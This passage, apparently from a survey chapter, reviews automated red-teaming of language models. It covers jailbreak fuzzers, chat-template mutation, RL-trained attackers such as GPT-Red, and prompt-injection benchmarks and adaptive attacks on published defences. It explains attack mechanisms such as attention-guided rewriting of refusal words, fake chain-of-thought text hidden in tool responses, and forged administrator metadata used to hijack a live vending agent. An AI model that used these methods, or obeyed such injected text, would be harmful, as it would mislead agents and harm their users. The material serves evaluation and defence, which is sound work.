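*TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) keeps GPTFuzzer's approach but adds mutation operators, learns which ones to use and drops failing templates early. With a limit of 4,000 queries, it achieved 80% of 200 HarmBench goals on GPT-4, 97% on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 10%, 7% and 35% for plain requests. The judge was HarmBench's classifier, which counted many failed attacks as successes in the *JailMeter* comparison. The improvement over plain requests is too large to dismiss, but the exact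 percentages are not very reliable.

An outsider may be unable to send thousands of queries, since providers limit usage and can suspend an account after repeated attempts. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, therefore allowed at most 100 queries per request and concentrated on the first 25. Their system, TriageFuzz, saves queries by using an open model that the attacker runs locally. They call this model a surrogate, but it is not a replica, because it was not trained on the target's answers.

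TriageFuzz relies on different models tending to refuse the same prompts. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of several models to score how strongly a prompt inclines the model to refuse. The scores ranked prompts similarly across models, with correlations often close to 0.9. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since the test set mixed harmful and harmless prompts, and any safety-trained model should separate the two.

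The search then works as follows:

1. TriageFuzz reads from the stand-in's attention weights, which show how much each token influences the rest of the computation, which words contribute most to a refusal.
2. An attacker model groups these words into one to three phrases and rewrites them in several ways, leaving most of the prompt alone.
3. The program sends the new versions to the target and stops if the judge accepts an answer.
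4. If every version fails, the classifier scores how strongly the stand-in would refuse each one. Versions with lower scores get more descendants in the next round.

Step 4 replaces code coverage by letting the fuzzer use information from failed attempts. A version with refusal score s gets a share of the next mutations proportional to exp(−s/τ), where a smaller τ more strongly favours the versions with the lowest scores. In an invented example where τ is 0.2 and two versions score 0.9 and 0.5, the second gets about nine of the next ten mutations.

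On HarmBench requests to Gemma 7B, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate per goal with 18 queries, while the best earlier method needed 62. With 25 queries, it broke 88% of the goals on Llama 3 8B, 84% on GPT-4o and 80.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier methods broke 48.5%, 61.5% and 28%. A version that chose the words to mutate at random was slower, which suggests that the stand-in's guidance helps. The SmoothLLM defence, which randomly alters several copies of each prompt and combines the results, reduced TriageFuzz's success at 25 queries on all six open models. On four of them, TriageFuzz still did better against the defence than any earlier method did without it.

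A safety classifier called MD-Judge was the only judge in these experiments. A judge can make more errors on one attack's answers than on another's, so Chen and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that using the same judge for every method keeps the comparison valid even if the absolute rates are wrong. TriageFuzz rewrites the phrases that provoke refusal, which are often the ones that make a request harmful. If a rewrite removes the harm, the target may answer a harmless question and the judge may count this as a jailbreak. The attacker model was told to keep the original aim, but no one checked by hand how often it did.

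### Fuzzing the chat template

Before a chat model reads a conversation, software formats it with a chat template, which marks who is speaking and where each message ends, and adds a cue for the model to start its reply. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates this template and leaves the harmful request unchanged. Its five rules alter the system message, the earlier turns, the speaker labels, the boundary markers and the final cue.

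Crude changes to the template can make a model much less accurate. When an earlier attack, ChatBug, removed Llama 3 8B's entire template, the model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions fell by about 30%. TemplateFuzz therefore tests each new template on both harmful requests and exam questions, and favours templates that get the model to comply with the harmful requests without lowering its exam accuracy. It chooses among the five rules by combining each rule's past results with the bonus for rarely used rules from the bandit example above.

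Shen and colleagues tested twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The fuzzer ran for 100 rounds and tried one template per round on all 520 requests in the AdvBench collection, or 52,000 queries per model. On average, the best template for each model succeeded on 90.5% of the requests and the best five together succeeded on 98.2%, while accuracy fell by only 1.1%. Because the same requests were used to choose the best templates and to measure their success, the rates might be somewhat lower on new requests.

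The judge was a fast set of word rules. On 520 answers that two of the researchers labelled, it caught 92.7% of the successes and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the failures. The paper also reports an accuracy of 88.3%, which can't be right, because those two rates imply about 92%. A false positive rate of 8% couldn't alone produce a 90% success rate, so most of the reported successes probably met the researchers' own standard.

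How much the attack matters for security depends on the threat model. Anyone who can edit an open model's chat template can usually also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the attack gives them little new power. The attack does show that the refusals depend on a particular format. One plausible explanation is that safety training used only that format, but Shen and colleagues leave the cause open.

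Customers of a commercial service cannot edit the template, so the researchers put imitations of mutated templates into ordinary prompts. They ran 50 rounds on 100 requests. The best single prompt succeeded on 40% of the requests with Qwen-Plus, 55% with GPT-4, 69% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100% with DeepSeek-Reasoner. The best five prompts together succeeded on at least 80% with each of the five services tested. The researchers call this a preliminary study and say they notified affected developers and delayed publication by three months.

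### One fuzzer, several scores

Chen and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both ran GPTFuzzer again for comparison, with much smaller budgets than the original 500 queries per question:

| Tested by | Target | Queries per request | Goals broken by GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 50 | 16% |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 74% |
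| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 25 | 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 25 | 5% |

The rates differ so much because the experiments used different targets, budgets and judges. Shen and colleagues also replaced the model that writes GPTFuzzer's mutations with a cheaper one, though they say they first reproduced the original results with it. Researchers who present a new method also have little incentive to get the best results from an old one. A curve of success against the number of queries would make such results easier to compare than a single rate does.

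### Evolutionary prompt search

Evolutionary search resembles fuzzing but works with a population of prompts. The program scores the prompts, keeps the best and combines or alters them to produce the next generation. AutoDAN, an early example that needed access to the target's weights, changed its prompts at both the word and sentence level.

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a version that needs only the target's replies. A small open model with 7 billion parameters writes the prompts and can merge several parents, taking a different technique from each. The program also sorts refusals into types and looks up which techniques to try against each type. It chooses among 14 families of attack by Thompson sampling, another solution to the bandit problem. For each family, it draws a random success rate that fits the results so far, then uses the family with the highest draw. Draws vary widely for families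 with few tries, so the program still chooses those families occasionally.

The reported success rate is 100% on all 36 targets, which include GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. In measurements on five of the targets, the median was 24 queries per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed openly acknowledge a weakness in the success rate. The judge that guides the search also decides the final score, and the search ends as soon as that judge accepts an answer. The 100% rate therefore shows that the program always found an answer its judge accepted, but not that the answer was always harmful. Their experiments also found no measurable benefit from sorting the refusals.

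### Scanners

Some automated testing tools send prompts from a library instead of searching for new ones. garak, an open-source program that NVIDIA maintains, works much like a network vulnerability scanner. Each of its probes contains prompts for one kind of failure, such as known jailbreaks, prompt injections or the leaking of memorised text. The program sends the prompts to the target, checks the replies with detectors (word rules or trained classifiers) and reports how often each probe succeeded.

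Most probes in the scanner garak do not adapt to the target's replies, although a few use another model to write new attacks in response. A fuzzer uses each result to choose its next input, so it is better at finding new failures. Like a benchmark, garak is better for comparisons, because a developer can repeat the same probes after an update. But because its prompts are public, developers can train a model to refuse them without making it much safer against variations.

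### How many successes survive a human check

Moshood and colleagues used mutation without feedback to test whether models behave as their developers' safety documents claim. Their system, LEST, altered 97 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark using seven operators, such as swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing or changing which social group a request mentions. After automatic checks on grammar and meaning, 1,836 altered requests remained. The researchers sent these to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had each refused more than 95% of the originals.

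Three automated judges voted on every answer and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with the altered one. Three researchers then examined each case to check whether the altered request was still harmful in the same way and whether the answer actually provided what it asked for. Only 19 cases (6.1%) met both criteria.

In 159 of the 312 cases, the alteration had changed the aim of the request. To take an invented example, a few substitutions might turn a request for help forging a prescription into one for help filling in a prescription, which a model may reasonably answer. In another 65 cases, the researchers found the aim unclear or could not agree on it. They then checked the answers in the 135 cases where the aim was intact or unclear, and found that 94 did not really comply.

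Most alterations kept the harmful aim of the original request. In a sample of 150 altered requests, 89% did so, compared with 28% of those that led to an apparent success. A request that has lost its harmful aim is more likely to get an answer, so searching for successes also selected defective alterations. Checking a random sample of a fuzzer's mutations would miss this problem. Repeating the test doesn't reveal it either. When Moshood and colleagues sent the flagged requests four more times, the judges still counted about 80% of the answers as compliance.

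The 19 confirmed cases still provided counterexamples to six of the nine documented claims that the study could test by looking for broken refusals. In all five runs of one case, Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another. The three researchers who checked the cases agreed only moderately well, and they looked only at cases the judges had flagged, so they could not find any successes the judges had missed.

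Multiplying published fuzzing scores by 6.1% would be a mistake. LEST ignored the target's replies, so real successes were rare, at about 0.6% of the roughly 3,400 answers to altered versions of requests the model had first refused. At that rate, false alarms easily outnumber real successes. A guided fuzzer should find more real successes, which would raise the share of reported successes that a human check confirms. But it steers towards whatever its judge accepts, including the judge's mistakes, which would lower that share. The LEST results can't show which effect is larger.

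A fuzzer's design affects how much to doubt its reported successes. GPTFuzzer and TemplateFuzz insert the harmful request unchanged, so it cannot drift, although the judge may still misclassify the answer. Systems that rewrite the request, such as TriageFuzz, are prone to both errors, so their scores need more scrutiny. A modest human check would resolve much of this doubt. If researchers examined 100 randomly chosen successes and confirmed 80, they could say with 95% confidence that between about 71% and 87% of all reported successes were real.

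## Experiments with trained attackers

Most fuzzers learn which prompts to alter and how, but the model that writes the new prompts stays the same. A trained attacker is a language model whose weights change as its attacks succeed or fail, so what it learns on one goal can help with the next.

### Rewarding one model for breaking another

An early example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Perez and colleagues (2022). They had a language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies. They used some attackers with just a prompt and trained others with reinforcement learning.

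The training resembles the kind that teaches a chat model to refuse, except that the reward goes to successful attacks. Many recent studies use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which one step goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as making an email assistant forward a file, and writes a group of attacks.
2. The training program runs each attack on the target. A judge or a fixed check gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
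3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attack's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attack's advantage.
4. The program shifts the attacker's weights so that attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If two attacks out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, the attacker learns nothing because no attack is better than the average. Some researchers therefore give partial credit for near misses.

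The reward is harder to define for prompt injection than for offensive replies. An attacker can use an injection for anything the user didn't want, from leaking a file to answering in another language, and no single judge can score every goal. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had a language model invent the goals and a way to score each one. They then trained an attacker to make several attempts in a row and gave it extra reward for attempts that differed in style or tactics from the earlier ones.

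### Why attackers repeat themselves

The extra reward was added because automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*.

The basic reward encourages repetition. Suppose an attacker learns to hijack an agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished. It gets full reward each time this works, and trying something else only risks failure. After enough training, it may write little else, which researchers call mode collapse.

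A diversity term rewards variety, but the developer has to decide how to measure it. RL-Hammer, a recent prompt injection attacker, has used rewards for attacks that differ from each other in wording or in their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Another, PISmith, rewards randomness in the choice of each token, but cuts this bonus once attacks succeed often enough. Both measures are based on the text of an attack, not on how it works. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker could earn the diversity reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while reusing the same strategy.

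### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Repetition matters most in adversarial training, where a developer retrains a model on the attacks to make it more robust. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attacker that finds more attacks also provides better training material.

The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They then retrained one copy of the model on PISmith's injections and another on RL-Hammer's, and tested both on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that were not used in training either copy. Two of these attacks could revise an injection about 250 times per task.

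Under whichever of the three attacks worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection fell for 47.5% of the tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's for 27.5%. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. They also tested a new attacker of their own, PIPETTE-Red. Converted from percentages, the numbers of hijacked tasks out of 40 were:

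| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Retraining on PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first row shows a large gap. By a simple two-sample test, even that gap would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The comparison is between two retrained models, so it doesn't show that retraining made either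 one easier to hijack than the original.

He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to repetition. To measure it, they had a language model describe how each injection diverts the agent, then used a statistical method to reduce thousands of descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies. A second model graded how well the dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. This score should rise during training if an attacker keeps discovering useful strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 of its 250 training steps.

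This explains why a larger collection might not help, but not why it would do worse, since both attackers got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that repetition is the only cause, and that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgements.

PIPETTE-Red turns the same measure into a diversity term. Only successful attacks earn a bonus, equal to 1 minus their score. An attack that the dictionary already explains well, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. The program rebuilds the dictionary regularly and keeps the old strategies in it, which stops the attacker from returning to them for easy reward.

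On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red produced the largest collection, 8,299 injections, and training on them produced the most robust model in every setting. A larger collection therefore did no harm when it was also more varied. The results of supervised training need more caution, because an agent that gives up easily is also hard to hijack. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining, about 16% after supervised training on either older collection, and 30% after training on PIPETTE-Red's collection.

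The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check whether the data it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers with about 250 tries per task hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested, and the agents remained about as useful as before. The model that wrote these attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers expect a larger budget might achieve more.

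### Self-play as a two-player game

Self-play is another way to stop an attacker from relying on one trick. The attacker and a defender train at the same time, so a trick stops earning reward once the defender has learned to resist it.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open example called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a simple harmful request and rewrites it to make the harm less obvious. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Each role can reason privately before it acts. A judge model then decides whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. If the answer was harmful, the defender loses a fixed number of points and the attacker gains the same number, which makes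 this part of the game zero-sum.

The researchers prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game, in which the defender's reward runs from −1 to 1 and a plain refusal always scores 0. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender must score at least 0 on average, because otherwise it would switch to refusing everything. The defender can't score below 0 on any single prompt either, because the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below 0. The judge would therefore rate the defender's answer to every possible prompt as safe.

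The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues accept that this may be difficult in practice. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the judge. A defender that refuses every request would satisfy the guarantee, so the real training game includes harmless requests written to look suspicious and penalizes a defender that refuses them.

Self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. It also improved robustness on the WildJailbreak benchmark by 65.5% over a defender trained on fixed attacks. However, the diversity figure is based on sentence embeddings, and results from RL-Hammer suggest that embeddings can differ while the attack strategy stays the same.

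### GPT-Red

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used a trained attacker to test the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much more ambitious attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it to attack, using about as much computing power as the company spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest published training run for safety.

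In the threat model for indirect injections, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It might control a search result, the body of an email or a banner on a web page, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it will alter. For direct injections, it writes a message to try to override higher-priority instructions. In both cases it can test a limited number of drafts on the target, and sometimes it sees everything the target did in response, along with token probabilities. An outsider would rarely see so much of a commercial agent, so the results apply to a well-informed attacker.

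Each round of training begins with an ordinary task, such as writing code or searching the web, and a malicious goal, such as leaking simulated private data or deleting a directory. GPT-Red tries out draft attacks and submits one. If the attack breaks the rules of the threat model, GPT-Red earns nothing. Otherwise the program inserts the attack into the defender's work, and the defender continues. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the malicious goal, and the defender earns one if it completes the original task without being misled.

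Self-play alone didn't prevent mode collapse. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to probe each one for weaknesses. Attacks that an early version of the attacker found against one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

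Late in training, the attacker developed the "fake chain of thought" strategy. It writes text that resembles the target's private reasoning and hides it in a tool response, and the target continues as if it had reached those conclusions itself. Another research group independently discovered the same weakness.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of a public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The test scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the test scenarios and human competitors in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

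Not all of this lead comes from the training. An untrained GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack per scenario did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could test drafts on the target. It is also not entirely clear what the percentages measure, since the announcement describes success across scenarios and the paper describes an average success rate. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never produces.

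In a test on a real product, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy takes messages from customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Its message contained false metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is good evidence that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system, but one vending machine is too small a sample to estimate how often they do.

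In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They progressed similarly on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

### How much safer GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model series, GPT-5.6. It reports that one model in the series, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in environments held out from training. This rate is per attempt, so an equally good attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts could still have up to about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

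OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, and it trained the final model on this attacker's output. The 0.05% therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist GPT-Red, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do against an attacker that uses different strategies. The experiments by He and colleagues give a reason to worry, since a model can train on thousands of successful attacks and remain vulnerable to strategies missing from that collection. GPT-Red's many defenders should reduce the risk, but Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of its attacks partly by reading them.

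Other results in the paper are less favorable and probably more informative. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Errors in the labels and scoring account for some of the failures, though the paper doesn't estimate how many. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time.

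After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on GPT-Red as the attacker, but it covers only old attacks.

Wallace and colleagues concede that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or span several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks for forbidden content, so its results are least informative about these. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teams, along with other safeguards and monitoring. It also keeps GPT-Red internal because it would be valuable to real attackers.

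### Attackers that learn during the attack

GPT-Red's weights stop changing when its training ends, so during an attack it can learn only from the conversation so far. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead continue training their attacker during the attack, separately for each harmful request.

The attacker is a small open model with 7 billion parameters. By default, it makes 120 attempts at a request, in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, the program scores the target's replies and adjusts a small set of additional weights in the attacker. It resets these weights before the next request. The method needs only the target's replies. Because a hard request may produce no successes for many rounds, the score includes partial credit for answers that are relevant, convincing and specific.

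The researchers also changed the advantage formula. An attacker needs only one success, so improving its best attempts is more useful than raising their average quality. Red-TTT gives each attempt a weight proportional to exp(βr), where r is its reward and β controls how strongly the weights favor the best attempts, and then subtracts the average weight. If four attempts have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1, GRPO would give the third an advantage of zero because its reward equals the average. Red-TTT gives it about −0.14 and the fourth 0.56, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. β rises over the rounds, which lets the attacker explore more widely at first.

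Hu and colleagues compared Red-TTT with a Best-of-N attacker that started from the same model and made the same number of attempts without learning. Across four targets and three starting attackers, Red-TTT succeeded on an average of 72.4% of HarmBench requests, compared with 55.9% for Best-of-N. Learning raised the success rate in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 percentage points, even when the starting attacker had already been trained to produce jailbreaks with reinforcement learning. In one combination, Best-of-N needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT.

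The gain depends on several design choices at once. On Llama 3 8B, Red-TTT succeeded on 66% of requests and the attacker without learning on 49%. Most changes to a single component lowered Red-TTT's rate to between 46% and 56%. The consistent gains on the other targets make it less likely that this sensitivity comes from tuning the settings to one test.

A bigger concern is that the HarmBench classifier, which accepted many failed attacks in the *JailMeter* comparison, helps determine both the reward and the final success rate. Hu and colleagues had a separate Gemini model rescore the answers, and Red-TTT kept its lead. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although the size of the gain remains uncertain.

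Two older methods that feed the target's replies back to the attacker as text, PAIR and TAP, did much worse than Best-of-N in this study. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues found that a stronger attacker used its queries more efficiently when it could read the results and revise. A small model may be poor at learning from a long record of failures, in which case changing its weights would help it most. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker as capable as GPT-Red would gain as much.

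## Experiments on prompt injection in simulated workplaces

A trained attacker such as GPT-Red starts with a known place to write, for example the body of an email. A red team testing a new product must first find out where an outsider could write and what the agent might do after reading the text.

### Exploring a system for injection points

The exploration has four steps:

1. List every source of text that the model reads, and note who can write to it.
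2. List every action the model can take, and mark those that would do harm if a stranger chose them.
3. Pair each source that outsiders can write to with each harmful action.
4. For each pair, plant an instruction in the source that asks for a harmless version of the action. Then give the agent an ordinary task that makes it read the source, and see whether it obeys.

The harmless version of the test uses a marker goal, an action the agent would never take unprompted. If the agent takes it, the agent is following the planted text.

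Take an assistant that manages one employee's email and calendar. It reads incoming emails, calendar invitations and documents in a shared folder. It can send an email, add a guest to an event and delete an email. Working on a test account, the tester picks three marker goals: emailing a random code word to the tester's own address, adding a second test account to a dummy event, and deleting a dummy email. Three sources and three actions make nine pairs. With 20 runs per pair, the results (invented here) might be:

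| Source, and who can write to it | Send an email | Add a guest | Delete an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming emails (anyone) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Calendar invitations (anyone with the address) | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Shared documents (partner companies) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product is most vulnerable to prompt injections in invitations. This may be because its software labels emails as outside text but not invitations. Adding a guest to an event could leak private information because guests can read the event's notes, even though the action looks minor.

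Where no injection succeeded, the tester should check the logs to see whether the agent opened the shared documents, and should ask the agent openly, as the user, to carry out each marker goal to confirm that it can. Even if both checks pass, 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. A better-worded injection might also succeed.

### AgentDojo

Researchers who want to compare models or defences need the same workplace each time. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the one that most later studies use. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools between them. Each has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo combines every task with every goal in the same environment:

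| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each case, the program puts the injection into text that the agent must read to do its task. The agent then works with the tools as it would in a real product, and fixed checks determine what happened, for instance whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

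They report three measures:

- Usefulness without attack (benign utility) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

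All three are necessary. An agent that stops working whenever it sees something suspicious would have a very low attack success rate, but anyone who could email it could stop it from working.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. The attack succeeded in 48% of cases. It succeeded in only 1% of cases against Command R+, a weaker model that completed just 25% of ordinary tasks. A model that can't carry out the user's instructions often can't carry out the attacker's either. The paper gives a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o's 69%, which would be right for 629 independent trials. But the figure is based on only 97 different tasks, so a margin of about 9 points is more realistic.

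These models are obsolete, but some of the findings still matter for interpreting newer scores. The researchers tried four ways of phrasing the injection on GPT-4o. Three succeeded in less than 6% of cases, while the fourth, which presented itself as an important message from the user, succeeded in about half. Addressing the model by the wrong name halved that rate. A low attack success rate may therefore only reflect poor wording by the tester. Attacks also rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a security code, so an agent that carries out a harmless marker goal might still refuse to commit a real theft.

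The fixed checks also misclassify some results. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker wanted the agent to recommend hotel B. The agent correctly booked hotel A, then quoted the reviews, which mentioned hotel B. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because hotel B's name appeared in the answer.

### Newer test environments

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo is too easy for defences. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can score well by forcing the agent to stick to its first plan. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, so a defence can block every instruction it finds without lowering its score much. Real websites contain many harmless instructions, such as a request to log in before checkout.

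AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 security cases, set in online shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent needs. The average task takes about seven steps, compared with three or four in AgentDojo. The attacker's access is also more realistic. In one AgentDojo task, the injection is in the main text of a harmless person's website, whereas in AgentDyn's version the attacker can only buy the advertising banner and place the injection there.

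*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, scored its 40 tasks with both a language model as judge and automatic checks. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to the judge and 15.4% according to the checks. The gap was far larger for usefulness. Without any attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks according to the judge but only 37.5% according to executable tests. A gap of that size could easily hide the loss of usefulness caused by a defence, so scores from different environments are hard to compare.

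### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Most developers of defences have tested them with AgentDojo's fixed "important message" attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that they adapted to each one. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of adaptive attack:

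- Gradient-based attacks need the model's weights. The researchers found these the least reliable.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model trains against the defended system.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, using the target's responses and a critic's scores, for up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers took part through an online competition.

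They ran the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The results for two of the models, as the share of cases in which the attack succeeded, were:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
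| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks outside text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are injection detectors. MELON runs the agent again but replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to the outside text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker had read the MELON paper. The rate was higher because the attacker could then write injections that behaved differently in the two runs.

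The other defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded in 96% of cases. A trained attacker succeeded against StruQ, an earlier defence of this kind, in every case tested. It also redirected the model despite Data Sentinel, a detector that hides a secret test in its prompt. Attacks on the remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, which defend against jailbreaks, succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases.

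Part of the gap arises because the fixed attack gets one try per case, while the search keeps the best of up to 800. But the search rarely needed that many. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain the results.

Li and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. This seems too harsh for GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, although they note that results vary a lot between runs. With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every case but fell to the search in three quarters of them. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the well-known attack templates. If so, a 0% success rate for a fixed attack may only show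 that the model recognises the template.

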